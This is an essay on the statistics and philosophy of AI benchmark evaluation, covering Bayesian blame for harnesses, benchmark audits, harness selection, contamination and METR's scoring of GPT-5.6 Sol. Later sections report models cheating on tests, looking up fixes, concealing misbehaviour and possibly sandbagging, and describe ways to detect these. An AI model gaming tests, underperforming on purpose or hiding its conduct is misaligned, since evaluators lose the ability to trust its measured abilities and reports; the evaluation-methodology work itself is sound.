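Jantzen worried about overfitting, which means fitting a statistical model to the noise in one set of data. If the time horizons of 12 AI models are plotted on a logarithmic scale, a straight line, which has two adjustable numbers, will miss most of the points by a little, while a curve with 12 adjustable numbers can pass through every point. But each point is partly noise, so the curve will usually forecast the thirteenth model's time horizon worse than the line does.

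In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober use overfitting to explain why a successful prediction seems to confirm a theory more than accommodation does, which means building the theory to fit an observation already in hand. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when scientists fail to guard against overfitting. This seems right for corrections too. Every exception an evaluator makes for an awkward score works like another adjustable parameter. With enough exceptions she can fit any history of scores, but the fitted trend may be useless for predicting the next model's score.

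The prediction need not concern the future. Dellsén (2025) reports in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that early writers commonly distinguished prediction from accommodation by whether the theory or the observation came first. For Hitchcock and Sober, the distinction depends on whether the scientist used the observation in formulating the theory. On this view, an evaluator who repairs a harness because of one model's low score can test the repair on last year's models, provided that their scores did not influence her choice of repair.

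### Dividing the blame with probabilities

An evaluator cannot use these standards to calculate how much to doubt the trend and how much to doubt the harness. Jon Dorling used probability theory to divide this kind of blame in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). The example here applies his approach to an AI evaluation, using invented figures.

Suppose that before the test, the evaluator assigns a probability of 0.8 to H, the claim that the trend holds, and 0.9 to A, the assumption that the harness works. She treats the two as independent. The probability of a low score is 0.05 if both are true, 0.5 if the trend holds but the harness is broken, and 0.6 if the trend has failed, whether or not the harness works. She then runs the test and gets a low score.

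| Situation | Probability before the test | Probability of a low score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend holds, harness works | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.036 |
| Trend holds, harness broken | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.040 |
| Trend fails, harness works | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.108 |
| Trend fails, harness broken | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 |

The products add up to 0.196. The two rows in which the trend holds make up 0.076 of this, so the probability of H falls from 0.8 to 0.076/0.196, or about 0.39. The rows in which the harness works make up 0.144, so the probability of A falls less, from 0.9 to about 0.73.

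A firmer believer, who starts with 0.95 for H, responds to the same score by lowering H only to 0.75 but A to 0.58. A sceptic who starts with 0.2 for H ends at about 0.04, and her trust in the harness hardly changes, at 0.88. All three have reasoned correctly from what they believed before. A firm believer can therefore suspect the harness more than others do without being biased in how he handles the new score.

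However, the score carries the same weight for all three. A low score has a probability of 0.095 if the trend holds and 0.6 if it does not, so each must divide their odds on the trend by about 6.3. The believer's odds fall from 19:1 to 3:1. He ends up more confident than the others only because he started more confident. If he also gives the score less weight because it is surprising, he has used his prior belief twice.

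His suspicion of the harness also has to respond to what happens next. If he inspects the harness and finds that it works, his confidence in the trend should drop from 0.75 to 0.61. If he finds that it is broken, his confidence should go back up to 0.94. Weighted by how likely he thinks each outcome is, the two figures average 0.75, where he already stands. So he cannot expect in advance that an honest inspection will help the trend. (Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, argues that it can be rational to predict which way one's beliefs will move. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the standard view against him.)

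Suppose he skips the inspection and runs an independent test with a different, equally reliable harness, and this score is also low. His confidence in the trend falls to about 0.32, and his trust in the original harness rises from 0.58 back to 0.76. He had blamed the harness because he was sure of the trend, and he no longer is. A believer who doesn't regain trust in the original harness after the second low score is no longer following the calculation.

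The model can also represent an ad hoc correction fairly exactly. After seeing the low score, the evaluator who began with 0.8 for the trend might decide that she had never trusted the harness more than 60%. If she replaces 0.9 with 0.6 in the calculation, her belief in the trend ends at 0.61 instead of 0.39. No single step looks wrong, but she would not have revised her opinion of the harness if the score had been high, and if she really trusts it so little, she should also doubt the high scores it gave her last year.

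Philosophers disagree about whether this approach solves Duhem's problem. Michael Strevens, in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001), objects that the standard version begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and offers a different Bayesian solution. Mayo argues that the Bayesian solution fails. The example partly supports this criticism. The calculation keeps an evaluator consistent with her own starting beliefs, but she has to inspect the harness to find out whether it is broken.

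### Does this justify harsher scrutiny of surprises?

The scientists in Koehler's study rated research reports more highly when the reports agreed with their beliefs. They may have been reasoning as Bayesians should, since the believer in the example also trusts a test less when its result contradicts the belief. Lord and colleagues similarly wrote of the students in their study that people may reasonably give more credence to studies that agree with a well-founded belief.

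Thomas Kelly rejects this defence in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*. If two equally reliable authorities contradict each other, a person allowed to discount whatever conflicts with his existing belief will end up agreeing with whichever authority he happened to consult first. The order in which evidence arrives should not matter this much. The Bayesian believer avoids this problem because he gives every score its full weight and changes his mind about earlier harnesses when later scores come in. Koehler's scientists may have done the same, but we cannot tell from their ratings alone.

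Kelly does defend examining unwelcome evidence more closely. He imagines Socrates arguing for the immortality of the soul to Cebes, who does not believe in it. If Cebes says that the argument must be flawed because its conclusion is false, he is being dogmatic. If his disbelief makes him read the argument more carefully and he finds a real equivocation, his rejection is legitimate. His disbelief only explains why he looked. His reason for rejecting the argument is the equivocation, which even someone who wanted Socrates to be right would have to acknowledge.

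The same goes for a bug that an evaluator finds because she disliked a score. Her time is also limited, and checking surprising results is a good use of it. In the example, the firm believer should put the chance of a broken harness at 42% after a low score but only about 6% after a high one. Kelly points out that scientists generally work harder on anomalies than on results their theories already explain, and he doubts that this is unreasonable.

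*Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) adds to Kelly's defence the condition that harsher scrutiny is rational only when the person doing it can give the counterevidence a generous hearing. An evaluator can test herself on this before she starts checking by writing down what she would have to find, or fail to find, to accept the low score. If she cannot think of anything, no result of her checks would lead her to accept it.

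Even sincere scrutiny leaves three problems. One is that the prior may be biased. The believer's 0.95 strongly affected the result of the calculation, and he presumably based it on earlier scores. If he or his colleagues had already corrected those scores towards the trend, 0.95 is too high, and it will lead him to blame the next harness as well. Lord and colleagues recognised this danger, and thought the students they studied deserved criticism only if they had held their original views more strongly than the evidence warranted. It can be very hard to establish whether someone holds a belief about AI progress too strongly.

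Suppose an evaluator corrects a low score because it falls below the trend, and the corrected score lies on the line. Counting that score as further evidence for the trend would be double counting. If she would have kept correcting until the score fitted, it would have fitted whether or not the trend held, so the fit should not change her confidence in the trend. She has also removed the low score, which should have reduced that confidence. An independent check that finds a broken harness is different, because it could have found that the harness worked.

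Looking for faults only in low scores can bias an evaluation even if every correction is sound. Kelly imagines hearing about a man called Leopold only from someone who reports every unflattering fact about him and withholds the rest. The facts may all be true, but the picture of Leopold is still unfair. An evaluator who checks only low scores selects her own evidence in the same way. She may also think of five possible explanations for a low score but only one, progress, for a high score. Kelly notes that evidence supports a hypothesis less when people know of plausible alternatives. The high score will therefore seem to be stronger evidence of progress than it is.

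Kelly thinks that a person unaware of this process can still reasonably believe what her evidence supports, but that once she learns of it, she should become less confident in the beliefs that have probably benefited from it. *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* likewise argues that people whose views move apart can each be rational. This may well be true, but readers of an evaluation want to know whether the number is right, and a blameless evaluator can still publish a number that is too high.

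### Four questions to ask of any correction

In the earlier example, model B scored 41%, while its predecessor, A, had scored 63%. The evaluator then raised the token limit, and B's score rose to 58%. Four questions help to judge whether that correction was justified or ad hoc.

A correction is easier to justify if it predicts something new and someone has checked the prediction. The rise in B's score alone shows little, because a higher limit might help any model. If the old limit was holding B back, its score should hardly change on questions with short solutions, and it should also gain from a higher limit on a different benchmark. The case for Neptune became convincing once astronomers saw the planet near its predicted position, and the evaluator can run her own two checks in an afternoon.

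*Did the evaluator also apply the correction to results she welcomed?* She never gave A the higher limit, so her comparison fails this check. Similarly, a sceptic who removes leaked questions from a high-scoring model's test should also remove them from the tests of low-scoring models.

A correction rule made after the evaluator has seen the score may still be a good one, because nobody can foresee every fault. But it needs stronger independent evidence than a rule fixed beforehand, and she should admit when she made it. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate about prediction, quotes the philosopher Gardner's view that lying about whether one had predicted a result or only accommodated it would be "akin to fabricating experimental results".

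*Does she also report the uncorrected figure?* METR published its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol under each way of scoring the cheating, so readers could see how much the estimates depended on that choice. She can add "41% with the original limit" next to the 58% in one line. A reader who sees only the 58% has no reason to ask the other three questions.

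## Rechecking only the scores that surprise

Corrections can each be right and still produce a wrong score together. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, but the grader marks five correct solutions wrong and five incorrect ones right. The mistakes cancel out, so the model scores 60.

| | Grader marks it right | Grader marks it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model solved the task | 55 | 5 |
| Model did not solve it | 5 | 35 |

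An evaluator who expected a higher score checks only the 40 failures, finds the five correct solutions among them and raises the score to 65, while a sceptic checks only the 60 passes, finds the five bad ones and lowers it to 55. Anyone who reviewed the ten changes individually would agree with each. An evaluator who checks both the failures and the passes makes all ten changes, and the score stays at 60.

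Checking only the failures removes every mistake that lowered the score and leaves every mistake that raised it, so the new score is too high by the number of false passes. This can still be an improvement. With 20 false failures and two false passes, the original score is 18 points too low and the corrected one only two points too high. An audit of failures brings the score closer to the truth only if false failures outnumber false passes by more than two to one. But an evaluator who has looked only at failures doesn't know how many false passes there are, so she cannot tell whether she has made the score more or less accurate.

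### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a problem in the code and writes a fix, which is then checked with hidden tests. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, with three engineers reviewing each task. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

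OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company reviewed the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in at least 82 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

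If the engineers were right, at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark is faulty, and a model that can neither guess nor remember the hidden requirements will struggle to score above about 84%. The audit does not give a fault rate for the other 362 tasks, and there is no reason to expect the same 59.4% rate among them. It is especially uninformative about tests that are too lenient. OpenAI would seldom have picked tasks with such tests for review, since models usually pass them.

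There is still a good case for choosing the tasks this way. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 tasks, so 82 faulty ones could account for most of the room left for improvement. Tasks that every strong model passes cannot separate one strong model from another, and reviewing the other 362 in the same way would have taken more than 2,000 further reviews. Checking the failures helps show whether the benchmark can still measure progress near its ceiling, but estimating a model's true score requires checking the other tasks too.

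OpenAI was wise not to delete the 82 tasks and recompute scores, because deleting tasks from a set made up mostly of failures raises scores whether or not the tasks are bad. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks and all 100 of its failures are among the 138. Deleting 82 of the 138 at random would remove about 59 failures and 23 passes, raising the score from 80% to about 90% without anyone having found a fault in any task.

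OpenAI also had evidence of errors that raised scores. Its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, apparently helped by what it had seen in training. So OpenAI knew of large errors in both directions but not which were larger. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, advised other developers to stop too, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

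A few months later OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro as well, after the best models' scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a different way of choosing which tasks to review. An automated filter read each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and by their judgement 249 were broken (34.1%).

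This audit was better balanced because it also looked for lenient tests, which let an incomplete fix pass. The agents named lenient tests as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. But nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, and OpenAI does not describe mixing any of them in with the flagged tasks to see how often reviewers would call a sound task broken. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common verdict on any flagged task. The filter may have been excellent, or reviewers who see only flagged tasks may tend to call them broken. OpenAI did ask the engineers to form a view of each task before they read the filter's analysis, which should have reduced any such tendency.

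*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which audited every task, gives some support to OpenAI's figures. It judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, mostly because the description was ambiguous or the tests demanded particular names. Without the tasks that OpenAI faulted mainly for lenient tests, its two figures are about 23% and 25%, near the top of that range.

Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. On the agents' lower count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56. Lenient tests can explain some of these passes but not all, even if the model passed every task that had them. To pass the rest, the model must have guessed the hidden requirement, remembered the fix or found it somewhere.

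Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, checked the passing runs themselves. According to Hyrax (2026), it found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of them, either in the project's history or on the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor sells a competing model, but it reported a similar drop for its own. If Cursor had instead removed every pass with a looked-up fix, the score would have been about 32%, even though the model could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking anything up. An audit that only removes passes can therefore be as misleading as one that only excuses failures.

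OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, again without recomputing old scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions. An outsider with a list of the broken tasks could recompute the old scores only if developers had published which tasks each model passed. Researchers seldom publish this much. An analysis cited in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results.

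### A mathematics benchmark with wrong answers

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, built by the research organisation Epoch AI with funding from OpenAI. Its hardest group, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that people would check them all thoroughly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives a higher final count of 42% of problems, of which Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12.

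Epoch reviewed the whole benchmark, so the 42% describes all of FrontierMath, whereas the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified describes only the tasks that o3 found hard. Epoch's notice does not explain how the AI reviewers chose which problems to flag, and they may have focused on problems that models kept failing. This would matter less than it does for a coding benchmark, because FrontierMath asks for an exact answer, often a large number or a complicated expression. If the official answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem loses the mark, but a model that fails to solve it will hardly ever gain one, since it would have to make the same mistake as the problem's author. With almost no false passes, even an audit of failures alone gives nearly the right total. Consistent with this, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed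 similar.

Epoch recomputed only some of the old scores. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* quotes Epoch's announcement that it had filled in new scores for "a selection of notable models". If someone plots a trend using old scores for the models left out and new scores for the rest, part of the apparent progress will come from fixing the benchmark's errors.

Corrections to a benchmark can also be credited with score changes they did not cause. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that collects figures from several sources, gives GPT-5.5 about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. The arithmetic makes this doubtful. A score of 35% was 17 of the 48 problems that Epoch used for scoring. Epoch removed seven and corrected twelve, leaving 41, of which 29 were unchanged.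 Even if the model's 17 successes were all on unchanged problems and it then solved all twelve corrected ones, it would reach only 29 of 41, or about 71%. If it solved the corrected problems at the same rate as the unchanged ones, it would reach about 59%. A lucky run or different settings probably caused some of the remaining rise. Where the question itself has not changed, an evaluator can separate these causes by re-marking the old answers against the new key before running the model again.

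### Trying several harnesses and keeping the best

An evaluator can also raise a score by reworking the harness until the model does better, without changing the tasks. Suppose she tries five equally good versions of the harness, and their scores vary around 60% by luck alone, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the five will average about 63.5%. The expected gain is the standard deviation multiplied by the average maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. The gain is therefore about 4.6 points for the best of ten versions and 5.6 for the best of 20. A sceptic who keeps the worst of five will average about 56.5%, so the two could publish figures seven points apart for the same model.

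Unequal effort makes this worse. An evaluator who tries five versions on a disappointing new model but only one on its predecessor gives the new model an average advantage of 3.5 points, and she may feel that she was only being thorough.

Taking the best score is still right when the question is what a model can do at most. Somebody who wants to know whether a model could help an attacker break into a network has to assume that the attacker will look for a good harness too. An average over harnesses would be a poor measure of this, because adding a few bad ones would lower it. Scores from different harnesses also often differ by more than luck would explain. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an analysis by Epoch in which changing the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to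 15. Epoch compared three harnesses, and if luck alone gave scores a standard deviation of 3 points, the best and worst of three would typically differ by only about five points.

The evaluator still needs to test the version she has chosen on fresh tasks. Its winning score is partly a real advantage and partly luck, and she can't tell from the score how much is due to each. On new tasks the luck disappears, on average, and the advantage remains. A score of 60% on the new tasks would mean the search gained nothing, while 70% would mean the harness really is better. For the same reason, METR's rule is to adjust its harness on practice tasks that do not count towards the score.

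She could also give the model several attempts and count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. On FrontierMath this creates little risk of rewarding lucky guesses, because a guess almost never matches the answer key. Epoch tested GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 twice, once through the ChatGPT website and once with its usual harness. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved 13% of the problems in each run and 17% in at least one of the two. The 17% is a valid measure of what the model can do in two tries, as long as it isn't compared with another model's score from a single try.

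When Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro, its usual harness kept timing out, so staff ran the model by hand on the website. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model scored 31%, against a previous best of 19%. The timeouts were evidence of a fault regardless of the score. GPT-5 Pro's two earlier runs had given the same score on the harness and the website, which is some evidence that the website doesn't produce higher scores.

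An evaluator can also decide when a harness is good enough by comparing its results with somebody else's. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes checking a setup by reproducing the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This gives the evaluator a target other than her own expectations, and it would reveal most faults that lower scores, unless both setups share them. But if the developer's figure is too high, an evaluator who keeps adjusting her setup until she matches it will also get a score that is too high.

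GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day. Luck cannot explain the 37-point gap, which is more than twelve times the standard deviation in the example above, and progress in the model cannot explain it either, because the model was the same. Someone who plots an older model's score from the first harness next to Astra's 99.9% is therefore counting a 37-point difference between harnesses as progress between models.

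The right figure depends on what the second harness did. If it mainly stopped the model from losing track of its earlier moves, 99.9% may be a fair estimate of the most Astra can do. If it contained strategies that suit these particular puzzles, part of the score reflects the skill of whoever wrote the harness. An evaluator could find out by removing the harness's features one at a time, running other models with it, and testing Astra on puzzles made after it was finished. A harness full of puzzle strategies should also help weaker models a lot, and help much less on puzzles of a new kind. Until someone does this, the sensible course is to report both figures and to rank all models with the same harness.

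### Under-elicited, holding back or contaminated

Evaluators often explain a low score by saying the model was under-elicited, meaning that a better prompt or harness, or a larger budget, would have brought out more of its ability. If this is true, the model should do better with help that contains no part of the answer, and the improvement should carry over to new tasks.

Sceptics use the same explanation when a new model does something impressive. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objected that nobody had shown that earlier models could not do it. The new model might have succeeded because of better elicitation, or because OpenAI had searched many open problems for one the model could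 solve. The essay added that a mathematician had since got the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to reproduce the result.

Asking for this comparison was reasonable, but the reproduction came after the answer was known. Erdős had expected the conjecture to be true, and a person who knows it is false can use one sentence to steer a model away from trying to prove it. In a fair test, the evaluator would give both models the same prompt, written by someone who did not know the answer, and block their web access. If the older model still succeeded, the disproof would be weaker evidence of recent progress, but the result would also mean that people had underestimated the older model.

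In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) dealt with some of these problems by fixing the conditions in advance. They chose 68 open Erdős problems and gave five AI systems the same harness and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. They report the results for every problem, including the failures. An optimist could still argue that $300 was too little, and could test this by raising the budget for all five systems.

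Developers can spend far more on testing a model than outsiders do. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an evaluator from Epoch said that OpenAI had announced two scores each for o3 and o3-mini, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch's own test of o3-mini gave 11%. The evaluator did not know what had produced the higher scores and doubted that the public could get such performance from the model. So even if under-elicitation explains the gap, it may not matter to a customer.

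A low score might also mean that the model deliberately underperformed. Its developer might have trained it to hide an ability, or it might respond to signs in the prompt that a high score will lead to restrictions. An evaluator can test for the latter by running the same tasks with and without those signs. She can also look for scores well below chance. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right, with a standard deviation of 4.3, so a model that gets only 10 right has almost certainly recognised many of the right answers and avoided them. Or she can train the model briefly on correct solutions to some of the tasks and test it on others. A few dozen examples can hardly teach a difficult science, so a large improvement would suggest that the model already had the ability, though she should rule out that the examples only taught it how to format its answers.

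A model that underperforms consistently and skilfully would pass all these tests, because it would look just like a model that lacks the ability. Deliberate underperformance is therefore an easy explanation to abuse. An evaluator can dismiss every negative test by supposing that the model is better at concealment, much as a believer in Vulcan could have dismissed each failed search by supposing that the planet was a little smaller.

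When a score seems too high, the usual explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had seen the answers. OpenAI tested for this on SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answers away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited both for one task when given only the task's ID.

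This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but it does not show how much that raised their scores. A model may remember a fix that it could have written anyway. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are more informative, because ability alone would not be enough to pass their hidden tests. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, a name that the description did not clearly ask for and that nobody could work out from the bug. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that the parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software.

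The clearest test for contamination compares a model's scores on problems its developer could have seen with its scores on similar problems the developer could not. OpenAI has the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 scored problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, and Epoch withholds the other 20. If GPT-5.2 Pro had scored well because it had trained on the solutions, it should have done better on the 28. It solved 5 of those (18%) and 10 of the 20 withheld problems (50%).

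This counts heavily against contamination as the explanation for that record, but it does not exclude a small effect. The 20 problems that Epoch kept back may well be easier than the other 28, since a gap this wide in either direction would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if the two groups were equally hard. That difference in difficulty could hide some benefit from having seen the 28. Models from companies without access to any of the problems could serve as a control. If they also do much better on the 20, an evaluator can use the size of their gap to estimate how GPT-5.2 Pro would have done on the 28 without any advantage.

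Contamination is also a matter of degree. Following the mathematician Terence Tao, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range from reproducing a published solution to combining known results in a way that would count as research if a person did it. One of GPT-5.4's solutions on FrontierMath fell in the middle. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model seemed to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. The benchmark allows models to look up papers, so the pass was legitimate, but it is weaker evidence of mathematical ability than the author had intended. Passes that surprised nobody may have relied on similar shortcuts, and Epoch would find out only by checking them too.

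## Discarding or rescoring runs

An evaluator can change a score without changing the tasks or the harness by choosing which runs to count. The simplest case is removing outliers, which are results unusually far from the rest. Suppose a model attempts an open-ended task ten times and scores 52, 54, 55, 56, 57, 58, 59, 60, 61 and 18 points. Its average is 53, or 56.9 without the 18. If the previous model averaged 55, the new model looks worse with that run included and better without it.

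Many researchers remove any result more than two or three standard deviations from the mean. The score of 18 is 2.8 standard deviations below it, so a cutoff of 2 removes the run but a cutoff of 3 doesn't. With only ten runs, a cutoff of 3 can never remove anything, because an extreme score also raises the standard deviation. Both cutoffs are conventional, so an evaluator who has seen both averages can choose the average she prefers and cite common practice.

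Removing the run also makes the average look more precise, since its standard error falls from about 4 points to 1. If a server crash caused the score of 18, the smaller standard error is correct. If the model does fail badly about once in ten attempts, both the higher average and the smaller standard error are misleading.

### How exclusion rules create false findings

Researchers can measure the harm from removing outliers with simulated data, because they know whether the simulated groups really differ. They generate two groups that do not, remove the outliers, and count how often a standard test still reports a difference, which should be 5% of the time. Bakker and Wicherts (2014), in *Outlier removal, sum scores, and the inflation of the type I error*, found that the problem was particularly severe when researchers could change the cutoff after seeing how it affected the result. Karch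 (2024), in *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, reports that even automatic removal produced false differences up to 20% of the time in Bakker and Wicherts's simulations.

Automatically removing runs makes the data look less variable than they are, as in the example above. Choosing the cutoff after seeing the results adds another problem, because each cutoff the researcher tries is another chance of a false finding. Five independent tests would give a false-positive rate of 23%. With five cutoffs, the rate would be between 5% and 23%, because the analyses share most of their data.

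Bakker and Wicherts recommend keeping the outliers and using a test that is less sensitive to them, such as the Mann-Whitney-Wilcoxon test, which uses only the rank order of the results. The run that scored 18 would then count as the lowest of the ten, just as it would if it had scored 50.

André (2022), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, blamed a narrower mistake, which is looking for outliers separately within each group instead of across all the data. A survey of recent papers in a leading psychology journal found both methods in wide use. In André's simulations, removing outliers within groups raised the rate of false findings, while removing them across groups never did. André concluded that an exclusion rule should be blind to the hypothesis. An evaluator comparing two models would follow this advice by pooling both models' runs and applying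 one cutoff to all of them.

Karch replied that a blind rule can still distort results. In similar simulations where the groups really did differ, by 0.8 standard deviations in the simplest condition, the rule mostly removed low results from the weaker group and high results from the stronger one, which pulled the averages together. In one condition with a cutoff of 2, the estimated difference was 18% too small, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true difference only 56% of the time. When the groups had equal averages but one had four times the variance of the other, false findings returned, and in the worst conditions every test gave a false positive. *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, another reply to André, argues that the right rule depends on how the bad data arose, and that removing outliers within groups is sometimes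 better.

Karch's objection matters for AI evaluation because a new model may well be both better and more erratic than the old one. A blind rule stops an evaluator from choosing exclusions that suit her, but it doesn't guarantee a correct estimate. Karch concludes that nobody should remove a result merely because it is an outlier. Evidence of an error, such as a reaction time too short for any human, can justify removal. For an AI evaluator, a surprisingly low score is a reason to check the log, but not to discard the run unless the log shows an error such as a server crash.

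### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

When a model cheats, the evaluator has a reason to discard or rescore the run even if its score is ordinary. She still has to choose how to handle the run, and her choice can affect the result more than everything else in the measurement.

In a June summary, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with its usual harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its results by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. METR calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways.

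| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What it assumes the model would have done without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Failed every time |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Succeeded about as often as in its honest runs on similar tasks |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Succeeded every time |

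Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings. That is about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months, the rate that Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart. It is more than two and a half years at the rate METR first reported, one doubling every seven months.

The confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the sample of tasks and runs, but not for the choice of scoring rule. Under the standard rule, it runs from 5 to 40 hours, which is three doublings, and both of the other estimates lie outside it.

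The model's rank also depends on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview, for which METR had estimated at least 16 hours. A sceptic could use the 11.3-hour figure to say that OpenAI's newest model had failed to overtake its rivals, while an optimist could use the 270-hour figure to claim the largest jump METR had recorded.

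### Which rule comes closest to the truth

The right scoring rule depends partly on the question. A company that pays for working software gets nothing from a run that passed the tests by cheating, so it should count that run as a failure even if the model could have done the task honestly. Measuring the model's underlying ability is harder, but the true figure probably lies between the low estimate of 11.3 hours and the high estimate of 270 hours.

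Discarding cheating runs and counting them as failures, which is the standard rule, can both misstate a model's ability, depending on why it cheats. If it cheats when it is stuck, it would have failed most of those runs anyway, so discarding them makes it look too capable. If it cheats because cheating is quicker, it could have solved many of the tasks properly, so counting the runs as failures makes it look too weak. In Cursor's experiment on SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell only modestly when Cursor stopped it from looking up the fixes, which is some evidence that a model can cheat on tasks it is able to solve. But METR's longest tasks are harder than most bug fixes, so the result may not apply to them.

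An evaluator could close the loopholes and run the affected tasks again. This is slow, since METR says an ordinary evaluation already takes at least one to two weeks. A persistent model may also find another loophole. To keep the comparison fair, the evaluator would have to run earlier models on the repaired tasks too.

She could also tell the model more clearly what it may not do. METR believes that the harness prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. If so, part of the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours may come from how METR phrased its instructions. If she rewords the instructions after seeing a disappointing score, she should give the new wording to every model, because she would again be making a choice knowing the result.

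All three rules count an undetected cheat as an honest success, so a model that cheated just as often but hid it better would get a longer time horizon without being more capable. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol conceal misbehaviour, and it warns that if future models seem better behaved, they may have learned to evade detection.

Transformer also reports that Apollo Research, which tested the model too, found that it referred to being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. The model may have been less aware of the tests, or aware but not said so. Either way, reviewers cannot rely on a model's statements to learn what it is doing. They could estimate how much cheating they miss by closely reading a random sample of the passing runs that nobody flagged.

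### Why discarding runs loses the most useful tasks

Discarding the cheating runs produced the least certain estimate, even though it looks like a neutral compromise. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it cannot. The model's successes set a lower bound on its time horizon, and its failures on harder tasks set an upper bound. A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks, so most of the information about its limit comes from the few long ones.

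The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. At six runs per task, that is 30 runs. If a model cheats in all six runs of a task, discarding them leaves no data for that task, as happened to METR with several informative long tasks.

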